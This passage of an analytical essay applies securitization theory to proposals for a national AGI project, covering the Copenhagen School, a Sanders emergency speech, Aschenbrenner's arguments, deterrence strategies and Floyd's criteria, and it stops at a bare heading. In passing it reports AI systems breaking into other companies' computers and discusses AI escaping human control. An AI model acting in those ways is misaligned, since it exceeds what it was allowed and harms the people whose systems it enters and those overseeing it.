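# Securitization theory and the framing of AGI as a national security emergency

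## What securitization theory says

Securitization theory is an international relations theory about how issues become matters of security. According to the theory, no danger is inherently a security matter. It becomes one when someone with authority presents it as a threat to the survival of something people value, and those whose agreement counts accept that presentation. Their acceptance allows measures that the usual rules of politics would forbid, such as secrecy, emergency powers or decisions that bypass the legislature. Scholars have used the theory to study terrorism, migration, climate change and the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

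Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some writers and politicians regard it as a matter of national survival and want their government to build it in a crash programme before a rival does. Their usual model is the Manhattan Project, the secret American effort that produced the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Such a large, government-led programme is called a national AGI project. It would need more money, computing power and secrecy than legislatures usually grant, so its advocates have to argue for exceptional treatment. Securitization theory is an account of how people make such arguments and why some of them work.

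### Where the theory came from

For most of the Cold War, security studies dealt with armies and weapons. Security meant a state's capacity to defend itself against attack, and an analyst could in principle assess it by comparing the forces on each side. From the 1980s, a growing number of researchers found this too narrow and wanted to count poverty, human rights and the environment as security issues too.

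Ole Wæver and Barry Buzan, of the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute (hence "Copenhagen School"), were unhappy with both camps. The traditional scholars treated security as an objective condition, which left out the politics of deciding what counts as a threat. As for the reformers' approach, the Copenhagen scholars feared that talk of security would put the state at the centre of every issue it touched and encourage excessive, escalating responses outside legal and political control, according to Critical Legal Thinking's introductory article *Securitization (Copenhagen School)* (2025). Someone who calls poverty a security problem may only want more money for the poor, but the word also implies who should be in charge and how they should behave. A familiar example of escalation is the "security dilemma", in which one state arms itself for defence, its neighbours cannot tell this from preparation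 for attack and arm too, and everyone ends up less safe.

Wæver's *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), the essay that named the theory and shaped much of it, added a conceptual objection. If scholars keep broadening the meaning of security, the concept eventually covers the whole social and political agenda. They therefore needed a rule for distinguishing security issues from other serious problems. Wæver based that rule on how people use the word "security", an idea he had already tried out in a 1989 working paper.

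Securitization theory draws on J. L. Austin's idea of speech acts, from the philosophy of language. Speech acts are utterances that perform an action as well as describe it, such as saying "I do" at a wedding. Wæver treated "security" in the same way, arguing that an official who calls something a security matter is claiming a right to deal with it by special means. *The Absence of Methodology in Securitisation Theory*, published by E-International Relations, notes that Jacques Derrida's critique of Austin also influenced the theory. Readers still disagree about how much depends on the utterance alone. Derrida's influence favours the view that the utterance itself makes something a security matter, whereas a closer reading of Austin puts more weight on the understanding between speaker and listeners.

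Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde turned the idea into a research framework in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. They kept the traditional view that security is about survival, but agreed with the reformers that survival can be at stake outside military affairs. The book distinguishes five sectors in which it might be: military, environmental, economic, societal and political. It argues that researchers should study how particular people get particular things treated as threats, and what those people gain the power to do as a result, rather than draw up a list of threats.

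### The parts of a securitization

A *securitizing actor* is whoever makes the claim. Anyone can try, but in practice the actor is usually a government, a minister, a general or some other member of an elite whose warnings people take seriously.

The actor speaks on behalf of a *referent object*, the thing that is supposedly at risk and has a legitimate claim to survive. This is usually the state, meaning its territory, government and society, but it can also be an economy, a religious community, a form of government, an ecosystem or a single species. The choice of referent object largely determines who should act and against whom. In *national securitization*, the referent object is the nation and the threat is usually a rival state. In *macrosecuritization*, the referent object is larger than any state, such as humanity.

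The next element is the *existential threat*, the claim that the referent object will not survive unless somebody acts now. Many serious harms fall short of this. A recession puts people out of work and a bad flood can ruin a region, but governments deal with both through budgets and agencies, without anyone saying that the country's survival is at stake. The claim of an existential threat puts a problem ahead of all others, on the grounds that nothing else on the political agenda will matter if the referent object perishes.

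The *audience* is the people whose acceptance the actor needs. It may be the general public or a small group of legislators, officials or officers. Often the actor needs different things from several audiences. A prime minister who wants a war may need voters to believe in the danger and parliament to approve sending troops, and can win over one without the other.

*Extraordinary measures*, the last element, are actions that break the usual rules. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde mainly had in mind the use of force, but also mobilization, special powers and claims to a general right to use whatever means are necessary. The measures depend on the threat and on the referent object. A government might impose tariffs if it claims to be protecting an industry, or go to war if it claims to be protecting its territory.

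These parts become a securitization only when the audience agrees. The Copenhagen School uses the term *securitizing move* for presenting an issue as a threat to survival, whether or not anyone accepts it. E-International Relations' *Does Security exist outside of the speech act?* stresses that the audience decides whether the move succeeds. For example, a president who warns of mortal dangers but persuades nobody has made a securitizing move without securitizing the issue.

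Stritzel (2007) quotes a later definition by Buzan and Wæver, in which a successful speech act creates a shared understanding within a political community that something is an existential threat to a valued referent object, and so makes it possible to call for urgent and exceptional measures. This sets a fairly low bar, because the call for such measures only has to become acceptable, and the measures themselves need not follow. That is reasonable, since a government may win the argument for emergency powers and then decide not to use them. But it makes success hard to observe, because a shared understanding, unlike a vote or a decree, has no date. Two researchers looking at the same events can easily disagree about whether securitization took place, which causes much of the difficulty in applying the theory to AI.

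The school also places issues on a scale from *non-politicized* to *politicized* to *securitized*. The state does not deal with a non-politicized issue, and hardly anyone debates it in public. Governments make decisions and spend money on a politicized issue within the procedures of ordinary politics, which include open debate, published rules, legislation and courts. A securitized issue is one that somebody has successfully moved "beyond the established rules of the game", in the words of the 1998 book. Issues can move in both directions, and a move from emergency treatment back to ordinary politics is called *desecuritization*.

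Politicized and securitized issues differ on this scale in procedure rather than intensity. Ordinary politics can be furious, and it can produce bans, long prison sentences and laws passed in a week. An issue that decides an election is highly politicized, but it is not securitized as long as the people fighting over it accept the usual roles of legislatures, courts and journalists.

### What helps a move succeed

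Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde named several conditions that make an audience more likely to accept a security claim. One is that the claim follows what they called the grammar of security, which requires a plot with an existential threat, a point of no return and a way out. The audience has no reason to suspend normal rules if the speaker offers no remedy, or if there is no deadline and the matter can go through normal channels.

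The speaker's authority also matters. Authority here means a social position, not necessarily a legal office, that makes the audience inclined to listen on questions of danger. Heads of government and generals have it almost automatically, as do scientists in some fields. An activist without a title has to rely on other people's authority, typically by citing them.

The features of the alleged threat also matter. Claims of invasion are easier to believe when tanks stand at the border, as are claims of environmental collapse when a river has been poisoned. Such facts help a speaker make the case, but they never settle the matter by themselves, because someone still has to interpret them. A danger that is still hypothetical, or visible only to specialists, is harder to securitize than one that people have already seen do harm on a small scale.

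These conditions make securitization more or less likely to succeed, but they do not guarantee the outcome. Later critics have doubted that speech matters as much as the theory implies.

### Why the reality of the threat is left open

Securitization scholars do not begin by checking whether a danger exists, because the political treatment of a danger often does not match its size. Andrej Zwitter and Jaap de Wilde compared road deaths in 56 states, about 150,000 a year, with deaths from terrorism worldwide, which averaged 5,312 a year between 1994 and 2004. Although traffic killed far more people, governments handle it with licences, speed limits and insurance law, while in the name of fighting terrorism they have suspended civil rights, built mass surveillance and gone to war.

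A false claim can also succeed, as in 2003, when the case for invading Iraq relied on weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist. True claims can fail when the speaker lacks standing or the danger is hard to see. Since the truth of a claim does not determine whether it succeeds, any theory of why claims succeed has to rely on other factors.

A person can believe that a danger is real and enormous and still use securitization theory, because whether emergency treatment is a good way to handle the danger is a separate question. In the case of AI, the theory cannot help determine whether an AGI would escape human control or whether the first state to build one would dominate the others, which are questions for computer scientists and strategists. It can help explain what happens to decision-making once people in power start to speak as if they knew the answers.

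Wæver took a mostly negative view of securitization. He regarded it as a failure to deal with an issue through normal politics, and thought desecuritization was better in the long run. When an issue is treated as an emergency, fewer people make the decisions, and the debate that would reveal mistakes is cut short. Securitization also gives rulers a tool against their opponents, since they can describe almost any opposition as a danger to the state. Wæver's 1995 essay drew on the end of the Cold War in Europe. Western détente had made the communist governments feel less threatened from outside, so they had less reason to treat dissent at home as a security matter, which left more room for ordinary politics.

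This preference was general, but the 1998 book acknowledged that securitization is sometimes unavoidable, as when a state faces an aggressor that will not be dissuaded. Other scholars think the school should have allowed more exceptions. Critical Legal Thinking cites critics who argue that the climate crisis is so dire that it ought to be securitized, because nothing less would mobilize the necessary resources. The debate on AGI involves much the same disagreement.

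### A worked example: Sanders declares an emergency

On 2 December 2026 Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, declared AI a national emergency in a speech to the US Senate. The speech contains nearly every element of securitization theory, and the parts that fit the theory badly are also useful to study.

Sanders is the securitizing actor. He is a well-known senator, and Gioino (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that he is due to return in January as chair of the committee on health, education, labour and pensions. These positions don't make him an authority on machine intelligence, and he said himself that he was no expert, so he relied on the authority of others. Curi (2026) described his prepared remarks in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* before he delivered them. They cited warnings about human extinction from Geoffrey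 Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, and invoked more than 1,000 scientists and the heads of AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. Executives are unusually persuasive here because they are warning about their own product.

Sanders named more than one referent object. *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a National Emergency* (Faisal, 2026) quotes his prepared remarks, in which AI threatens "our economy, our society and the future of humanity". *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) also lists jobs, privacy, democracy and children's emotional well-being. A politician could pursue most of these causes without any talk of emergency, and Sanders had been doing so. In October 2025, his office published a report warning that AI could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs. The claim he put at the top, that AI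 could escape human control and endanger the existence of humanity, is the only existential threat in the strict sense. Its referent object is humanity, although he called the emergency "national". He had already called AI "literally an existential threat" in March, when he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on data centres (VTDigger, *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want to halt data center production*, 2026).

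Sanders blames a small group of American technology billionaires, whom he calls oligarchs, rather than a foreign enemy. Curi notes that Sanders has called for working with China on AI safety. A speech that shared his fear of AGI but presented China as the danger would have led to quite different measures.

The measures he wants are in a bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which he wrote with Representative Greg Casar of Texas. They announced it on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. The summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets out its main provisions:

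- Nobody may develop or deploy a superintelligent AI system.
- Work on other advanced AI stops until a new federal regulator is running and has clear rules and a process for reviewing models.
- That regulator, a cabinet-level agency, monitors frontier models (those at or near the highest capability available), supervises the removal of dangerous capabilities and supervises the destruction of any superintelligence.
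- Companies that break the bans face the "corporate death penalty", and individuals face up to 20 years in prison, which the summary likens to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.
- The United States seeks international agreements and uses tools such as export controls to prevent superintelligence everywhere else.

These measures are extraordinary in severity, since few industries have ever faced anything similar, but hardly in procedure. Sanders asked Congress to pass a law setting up a regulator with published rules and an advisory board of experts. He did not ask for secrecy or for anyone to bypass the legislature. He also compared AI to products and businesses under ordinary regulation, complaining that AI has escaped it. If a toymaker's product killed children there would be an investigation, he said, and if a restaurant made its customers ill the state would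 close it. Casar made the complaint more bluntly in September, saying in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that cutting-edge AI is less regulated than the average food truck. A strict reader of Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde could conclude that Sanders used the vocabulary of security to demand more ordinary politics. It is still fair to call the speech a securitizing move, though a borderline one, because he presented AI as a threat to survival that justified exceptional action.

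The speech only partly met the conditions for success. Its plot was complete, with a threat to humanity, a demand for immediate action and a way out through the pause and the ban. But Sanders allowed that the experts' fears might be misplaced and said he would "rather be safe than sorry", an honest argument for precaution that weakened his case for an emergency. The features of the threat helped him more than they would have a year earlier. In November outages had hit banks, air travel, email and an internal communications system at the National Security Agency, and Sanders suggested that they might be the beginning of catastrophic breakdowns. The link to AI was contested. The administration said that the outages were not major coordinated cyberattacks, and President Trump said he was not worried. The announcement of the bill used firmer evidence, the admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta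 that their AI systems had broken into other companies' computers.

Congress was the most important audience, and it has not acted. Gioino reports that no vote followed the speech and that the bill has not moved since it reached the Senate Commerce Committee in September. The declaration also had no legal effect, because under the National Emergencies Act only the president can declare a national emergency and unlock the special statutory powers that come with it. The public's response is less clear. Giella cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and notes that voters in November passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres. But people who see a moderate risk have not necessarily agreed to suspend any rules over it, and a vote against a data centre may be about electricity bills. As of early December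 2026, the securitizing move has not succeeded. That could change after Democrats take control of both chambers in January, as Sanders plans to bring the bill back.

The example shows that emergency language can be used to argue for stopping AI development as well as for speeding it up. The bill's summary defines superintelligence to include any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which is close to the usual definition of AGI. Most writers reserve "superintelligence" for something well beyond human ability, so the ban would cover more than its title suggests. It applies to any "person or entity", and the summary mentions no exception for the government. On that reading, Sanders wants the government to help destroy the kind of system that a national AGI project would be set up to build.

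## The case for treating AGI as a national security emergency

The best-known argument for a national AGI project is *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He expected AI companies to reach AGI around 2027. AI systems would then take over AI research, in what he calls an intelligence explosion, and produce superintelligence by about 2030. The rest of his argument depends on this timeline being plausible, and concerns who should be in charge when this happens. He thinks it can only be the US government.

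### Aschenbrenner's argument

In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner begins the military argument with the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition barely matched the Iraqi army in numbers but destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war, losing 292 soldiers. He attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He argues that a state with superintelligence would have the equivalent of a billion scientists working day and night, and could make a century of military progress in under a decade. A lead of one to three years over a rival might then give as large an advantage as the coalition had over Iraq.

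The obvious objection is that a country able to retaliate with nuclear weapons need not fear conquest, even if its conventional forces are outdated. Aschenbrenner replies that superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrence as well. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage nuclear forces before anyone noticed them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Much of the case for an emergency depends on this speculative step. If deterrence holds, losing the race would be a serious setback for the United States rather than an existential threat.

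Aschenbrenner saw China as the rival. He conceded that in 2024 the best Chinese models only matched the second tier of American ones. But he expected the Chinese government to make an extraordinary effort once it understood what AGI meant, and he thought it could catch up by outbuilding the United States and stealing its technology. He believed that power, more than chips, would limit the largest computing clusters, and China had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total.

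Aschenbrenner worries most about theft. The security chapter of *Situational Awareness* identifies two targets, model weights and algorithmic secrets. *Model weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies the file has the model. *Algorithmic secrets* are the methods for training the next one, and an employee can give them away in conversation. According to Aschenbrenner, thousands of people at the AI companies knew the most important secrets, and hardly any of them had been background-checked. He predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. Companies could improve their security, but they cannot threaten staff with prison for talking, and they lack the government's experience of fighting off foreign intelligence services. He cites a security specialist who thought that China could probably steal the weights if it made the theft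 its top priority, even from a company that had made an all-out effort to protect them.

Aschenbrenner's concern about theft is also a concern about safety, because theft would shorten the American lead. He accepts that nobody yet knows how to control systems much smarter than people, and that developers may have to pause for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to work on the problem. A country with a two-year lead has time for such a pause, but one with a two-month lead will press on for fear of its rival. He has little hope of a treaty, since either side could break out of it quickly and would gain enormously by doing so. If he is right, someone who fears runaway AI has as much reason to want a secure American lead as someone who fears China.

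*The Project*, the chapter on the government's role, adds a constitutional argument that if superintelligence is the most powerful weapon in the world, the head of a private company should not command it. Democracies keep their armed forces in check through courts, legislatures and officers who refuse illegal orders. These checks have lasted for centuries, whereas the special governance structures of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested". The chapter also argues that regulation would not be enough, because the intelligence explosion would require life-and-death decisions every week on ambiguous evidence, which it compares to fighting a war.

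Aschenbrenner therefore forecast "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He thought the companies might merge more or less voluntarily into a joint venture with the government, or work for the Pentagon as Boeing does, but he did not expect literal nationalization. Congress might appropriate trillions of dollars, and a few hundred core researchers might move to a secure site. Private companies would develop the civilian uses after the most dangerous period. He also wanted more oversight than the Manhattan Project had, since even the vice president did not know about it, and suggested that the Senate confirm the key officials.

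In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner says his main claim about the Project, a government-led effort to build AGI, is a prediction and not a recommendation. But he also calls the Project the only sane option, which comes close to recommending it. The essays are a full securitizing move, since they treat the free world as the referent object, set a deadline at the end of the decade and propose a remedy that requires exceptional power.

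### How the forecasts have fared

Aschenbrenner expected frightening demonstrations, such as AI systems hacking critical systems by themselves, to push Washington into action around 2026 or 2027. The break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have admitted come close to this, and the federal government has become much more involved. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) blames the government for making two of the most capable American models unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June. By August the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, as *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported, and lawmakers were complaining that its strategy was ad hoc. In October *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described an unpublished federal framework as a de facto licensing system for AI models.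 Aschenbrenner had predicted that the government would be late and clumsy, so he can reasonably count all this in his favour.

But the government has so far tried to control what private companies build rather than build AGI itself. As of early December 2026, it has announced no AGI project, the leading companies have not merged, and their researchers have not moved to a secure site. Aschenbrenner's forecast could still come true, because he gave a range from late 2026 to 2028. However, a government that can switch models off and license new ones has less need to own the laboratory, a difficulty he did not discuss much.

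Aschenbrenner's forecasts about China have done worse, although he was right that China would be competitive. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for a commission that advises Congress, reports that Chinese companies narrowed the gap dramatically in 2025 and were working close to the frontier. They did this with much less investment and computing power. Four American technology companies made capital investments of at least $350 billion in 2025, against less than $40 billion for the main Chinese cloud providers, or $98 billion on the highest estimate Luong cites. The largest American training run listed for that year used about 33 times as much computing power as the largest Chinese one. With fewer chips, Chinese companies worked on efficiency and published their weights so that others would adopt and improve the models. In early 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 had the same score as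 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on a widely used index, at about a quarter of the price. Aschenbrenner had written that people overrated open models and that these would lag a couple of years behind.

The forecast of leaks is harder to judge, because a successful spy leaves little evidence and the 12 to 24 months it covered ended only in June 2026. The publicly known leaks happened in simpler ways. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), OpenAI has suggested that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by *distillation*, which means training one model on another's answers. American firms also sell training data to Chinese laboratories. In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, Dagher (2026) argues that the government should use existing law to stop these sales. Moving researchers to a guarded site would prevent neither as long as American companies kept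 selling data and offering their models to the public.

### The Commission's recommendation

Five months after Aschenbrenner's essays, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a national AGI project the first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*. Congress had created the Commission in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. The report urged Congress to set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It defined AGI as systems that at least match people in every cognitive domain and surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which many writers would call superintelligence. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report as a whole.

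Under the recommendation, Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the money to pay for them. The secretary of defense would give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest priority in the system for allocating defence supplies. Suppliers have to fill DX orders before any others, so the project would have priority for chips and equipment.

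*U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter behind the recommendation, argues that the country with a lead in key technologies will tip the balance of power in its favour, especially where being first brings lasting advantages. Chinese progress could also weaken deterrence in the Pacific. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the programme, told a hearing that if China reached AGI first, the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage", as The Washington Times (2024) reported. A country can survive at a disadvantage, so in the strict terms of securitization theory, the Commission proposed an emergency programme without quite claiming an existential threat.

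The same chapter found that the United States led in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models, and cited an estimate that Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. Such a lead could suggest that no crash programme is needed, but Kuiken told Axios (2025), shortly after DeepSeek's R1 had startled American investors and officials, that the United States should assume China could surprise it at any time and should not rely on the intelligence agencies for warning. This is a reasonable precaution, but it also makes the case for an emergency hard to refute, because a lack of evidence for a Chinese crash programme no longer counts against that case.

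Axios also asked whether humans could lose control of AGI. Kuiken said that there were risks along the way, and that he would take American democracy over the Chinese government "any day of the week". Most Americans would agree, but that doesn't answer the question, because it makes little difference who owns a system that nobody can control. Aschenbrenner makes the stronger version of the case because he explains how an American lead might give the US time to solve the control problem.

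### Deterrence and protection without a state project

Some people who accept that AGI is a national security matter do not want the government to build it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI. They share many of Aschenbrenner's premises, including that superintelligence could expose submarines, neutralize missiles and give one state a "strategic monopoly" on power. But they conclude that a bid for such a monopoly would be extremely dangerous for the country that made it.

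A state that starts a crash AI programme endangers every other state if it loses control of its AI, and has them at its mercy if it succeeds. Other states therefore have a strong reason to stop the programme, and Hendrycks and colleagues think they could do so fairly easily, by degrading training runs through cyberattacks or, at the extreme, by bombing data centres. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and believe that it already exists. They argue that governments should make it stable by agreeing on clear steps of escalation, building data centres away from cities and letting rivals see enough of what happens inside them.

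The rest of their strategy is less dramatic. Governments would track AI chips and protect model weights to keep both away from terrorists, and would build up domestic chip manufacturing. The strategy is milder than Aschenbrenner's because it needs no state laboratory, but its central measure is the threat to attack another country's industry in peacetime, which is an unusually clear example of an extraordinary measure. As a precedent, the paper mentions that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

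In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (*Just Security*, 30 November 2026), Tal Feldman, Kevin Xiao and Ibrahim Dagher argue more narrowly that Washington must treat the security of the leading AI companies as its own responsibility, not as a private business decision. They adopt Aschenbrenner's argument about theft but not his conclusion that the government has to run the research. States already help to protect privately owned banks, ports and power stations in a similar way. But the companies would keep building AGI, so the proposal does not answer his objection to private executives being in command of it.

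### Weapons language for public ownership

Spencer Ackerman, a journalist who has long criticized the American security state, makes the same objection from the left. In a column for the news site *Zeteo* in late October 2026, which he republished as *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), Ackerman calls for the government to nationalize the AI companies. He argues that their owners possess a "weapon of mass destruction" and should receive nothing for it. He calls this a "sovereignty question" between the people and a handful of oligarchs. Sanders's speech blames much the same people, but Sanders wants to ban the technology rather than have the public take it over.

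Ackerman is less sure than Aschenbrenner that the weapon works. He writes that outsiders cannot tell whether the companies are building an extinction machine, committing routine fraud, or both. He could argue for public ownership on grounds of jobs and democratic control alone, but calling AGI a weapon makes confiscation sound like disarmament.

He has in mind the Defense Production Act, which lets the president, for national defence, compel companies to accept defence contracts and control the distribution of essential supplies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains that the government could use the Act to claim most of the available computing power, which would in effect ban large training runs outside its own project without formally nationalizing any company. Lawyers dispute whether this would be feasible, especially without the approval of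 Congress or the courts. A president could use the same powers for Ackerman's purposes or for Aschenbrenner's, and a later president could inherit the result and use it for something else.

### Could a national AGI project be a just securitization?

The Copenhagen School's general preference for ordinary politics counts against all of these proposals. Rita Floyd, a security scholar at the University of Birmingham, gives supporters of the proposals a better defence. Just war theorists list the conditions under which a war is morally permissible, and Floyd does the same for securitization. In an interview with E-International Relations, she reserves full securitization for cases in which an audience accepts a claim of threat and those in power also change their behaviour. A national AGI project would count as full securitization, so it would have to meet all of her conditions.

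#### A real existential threat

Unlike the Copenhagen School, Floyd requires that the threat exist. The *Symposium introduction* that sets out her criteria describes such a threat as a danger sufficiently likely to destroy the referent object or its essential character. When the danger comes from another actor, she considers both that actor's capabilities and intentions.

The argument about capabilities is reasonable. Chinese companies work near the frontier, and the only state with superintelligence might well be able to dominate the others. The evidence about China's intentions is weaker. Aschenbrenner points to the Chinese government's record of repression and its designs on Taiwan, but admits that he does not know what it would do with superintelligence. Luong describes a Chinese policy of spreading AI through factories, logistics and public services, and notes that the Chinese term for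 general AI does not imply matching human intelligence. A government can change its aims, and a policy of wide adoption does not rule out a secret programme. Still, a Chinese conquest would require AGI to arrive soon, superintelligence to follow quickly, nuclear deterrence to fail, and China to get there first and attack, which are less likely together than any one of them is alone.

The argument that AI could escape human control relies on fewer assumptions about China, and the break-ins of 2026 make it easier to take seriously. But it is an awkward justification for a national AGI project, which would try to build the dangerous technology as fast as possible.

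#### A referent object worth protecting

The case is strongest when the thing to protect is a democracy and the lives of its citizens. For Floyd, a referent object deserves emergency protection if it serves basic human needs. A functioning democracy does, and its citizens' lives obviously qualify. Aschenbrenner's defence of democracy is also more careful than a claim that American values are best. He writes that he does not know what the right values are, and therefore wants to preserve societies that can correct their mistakes. The case is weaker when the thing to protect is a lead over China, as in much of the Commission's reasoning. A lead may help to keep people safe, but they can live decently in a country that is second in AI.

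#### Sincere intent

The securitizing actor must intend to deal with the threat, not use it as a pretext. There is little reason to doubt the sincerity of Aschenbrenner, who writes that he would almost never favour heavy government involvement in industry, but he would not be running the project. The president and the officials in charge would be, and nobody can know their intentions in advance. The intentions of the contractors also matter, because they would have money at stake. Tucker's August 2026 report on the secret safety measures mentions technology companies pitching ideas to keep getting federal contracts. A company can want a contract and also fear China, and an outside observer will struggle to tell which motive explains its actions, especially if the programme is secret.

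#### Proportionate measures

Securitization must not do more harm than it prevents. Any assessment of a national AGI project therefore has to include the dangers that the project itself creates, including an arms race, sabotage by rivals who reason as Hendrycks and colleagues expect, and the loss of outside scrutiny that comes with secrecy. If these are left out, the project passes easily because almost any harm is smaller than conquest or extinction, but the same reasoning would justify nearly anything if the threat were large enough.

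Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development but warns that a project without enough caution and security could damage national security more than leaving things as they are. The proposed safeguards include a board of technical experts with legal authority to block new training runs, an emergency pause that staff can trigger, and formal safety cases before each stage of development. These would make the project more proportionate, but they would also slow it down, and the project's purpose is speed. Aschenbrenner could reply that a large lead leaves time for the delay, but then proportionality depends on how large the lead is when someone asks for a pause.

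Floyd also expects the measures to be aimed at the threat. Senate-confirmed officials and extreme security for a few hundred researchers would meet that requirement, but a top-priority rating for the whole "artificial intelligence ecosystem" meets it less well because hospitals and universities buy the same chips.

#### A reasonable chance of success

Floyd requires that securitization have a better chance of removing the threat than less harmful alternatives. To meet this condition, the project would have to build AGI before anyone else, protect it from theft and keep it under control.

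The United States is well placed to build AGI first, but it reached that position without a national project. Security is the best argument for state involvement, though it is doubtful that a state project could achieve it. AI Frontiers describes a five-level security scale from the research organization RAND. The highest level, SL5, is meant to withstand intelligence services that put a thousand or more specialists on a single operation. By one measure, nearly half of the world's top AI researchers come from China, so many of the people the project most needs might never get a clearance. Others would rather join a start-up than move to a remote site. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, says that only the small groups with direct access to the weights would need to follow the strictest rules. But he also says that there is no reliable way to connect a model to the internet and be sure that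 nobody can extract its secrets. A project could keep its model offline, but the model would then lose most of its uses.

No one knows whether extra time would be enough to ensure control. Hastings-Woodhouse cites Anthropic's view that making advanced AI safe could be anything from very easy to impossible. Aschenbrenner himself is not confident that the government would be competent. He mainly argues that start-ups would be worse.

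Federal protection of private laboratories, deterrence and licensing are therefore important to the moral case for a national AGI project, because each would achieve some of the project's aims with less concentration of power. Aschenbrenner may be right that these alternatives will prove too weak, but the project's supporters would have to show it.

They would need to show even more to claim that the government has a duty to act. In *When is securitization morally required*, Floyd keeps the conditions of just cause, right intention and proportionality, but requires that securitization be the last resort instead of requiring a chance of success. Aschenbrenner's statement that there is no other way amounts to a claim that securitization is the last resort. But the US government began to restrict frontier models in earnest only in 2026 and has not yet taken over the security of the companies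 that make them, so it is too early to say that the alternatives have failed.

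## How a national AGI project would move AI out of ordinary politics

Floyd's conditions judge a national AGI project by its plan. Some critics expect the plan to change once work begins, because the arguments that win support for such a project also make it hard to question, slow down or stop. Gideon Futerman, a researcher at the University of Oxford, used securitization theory to argue this in a 2024 reply to Aschenbrenner. At the end of that year Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, added an argument about what secrecy and concentrated power would do to American democracy. With some points from other writers, the critics' argument runs as follows:

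1. The government claims that the nation's survival depends on building AGI first, since nothing less would bring in the money and the legal powers.
2. Officials classify the work, and security clearances determine who may know about it and who may speak.
3. Outside researchers, legislators and the public lose the information they would need to object.
4. Winning becomes the measure of success, so safety work counts as delay.
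5. Officials stop considering a pause or a joint project with other countries.
6. A lead over the rival should leave time to slow down, but using it would require desecuritization just when the claim of emergency is strongest.

No national AGI project exists, so much of the evidence comes from the history of the atomic bomb. Gibbons (2026) warns in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. That is a reason to use the comparison carefully, although advocates of a national project chose it themselves.

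### Why the project needs a claim about survival

Aschenbrenner and his critics largely agree about how a national AGI project would start. Legislatures do not give ordinary research the money and priority that he and the Commission have in mind. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner recalls that when the physicist Leo Szilard first warned of an atomic bomb, people thought it was unlikely and mocked his appeals for secrecy. The Manhattan Project began only after most of the scientists had come to believe a bomb was possible and the government saw an overriding need for it. Aschenbrenner expects a similar change of mind about AGI.

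Futerman objects that Aschenbrenner describes this change as something that will happen anyway, when essays like his help to bring it about. If AGI is so expensive that only a state in an emergency would pay for it, then declaring an emergency creates the short deadline that is supposed to justify the declaration. This argument was more plausible in 2024 than it is now, because American technology companies have since invested enormous sums without needing a government to declare an emergency. A national project would now need the claim that survival is at stake less to raise money than to gain authority over companies, chips and researchers already at work.

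The claim also changes how people argue. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), policymakers who equate leadership in AI with national security turn choices that have several legitimate answers into yes-or-no questions about survival. The major AI companies used the same framing in their comments on the federal government's AI Action Plan, but they did not use it to ask for a state takeover. Amazon, for example, wrote that open markets served national security best. Security language makes regulation harder to defend, but it does not by itself lead to a national project.

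An expensive race with a rival also doesn't have to be secret. Chessen and Martell (2025) agree that American leadership in AGI is vital to national security, but they think the Manhattan Project is too narrow a model and prefer the Apollo programme, which involved much more of society. Apollo was a contest with the Soviet Union, but the United States conducted it in front of television cameras. But being first on the Moon was very valuable because everybody could watch. If AGI is a decisive weapon that a rival could steal, its builders have every reason to hide it. The critics' next step therefore depends on the claim that AGI is such a weapon, which is central to Aschenbrenner's case.

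### Secrecy that outlived the war

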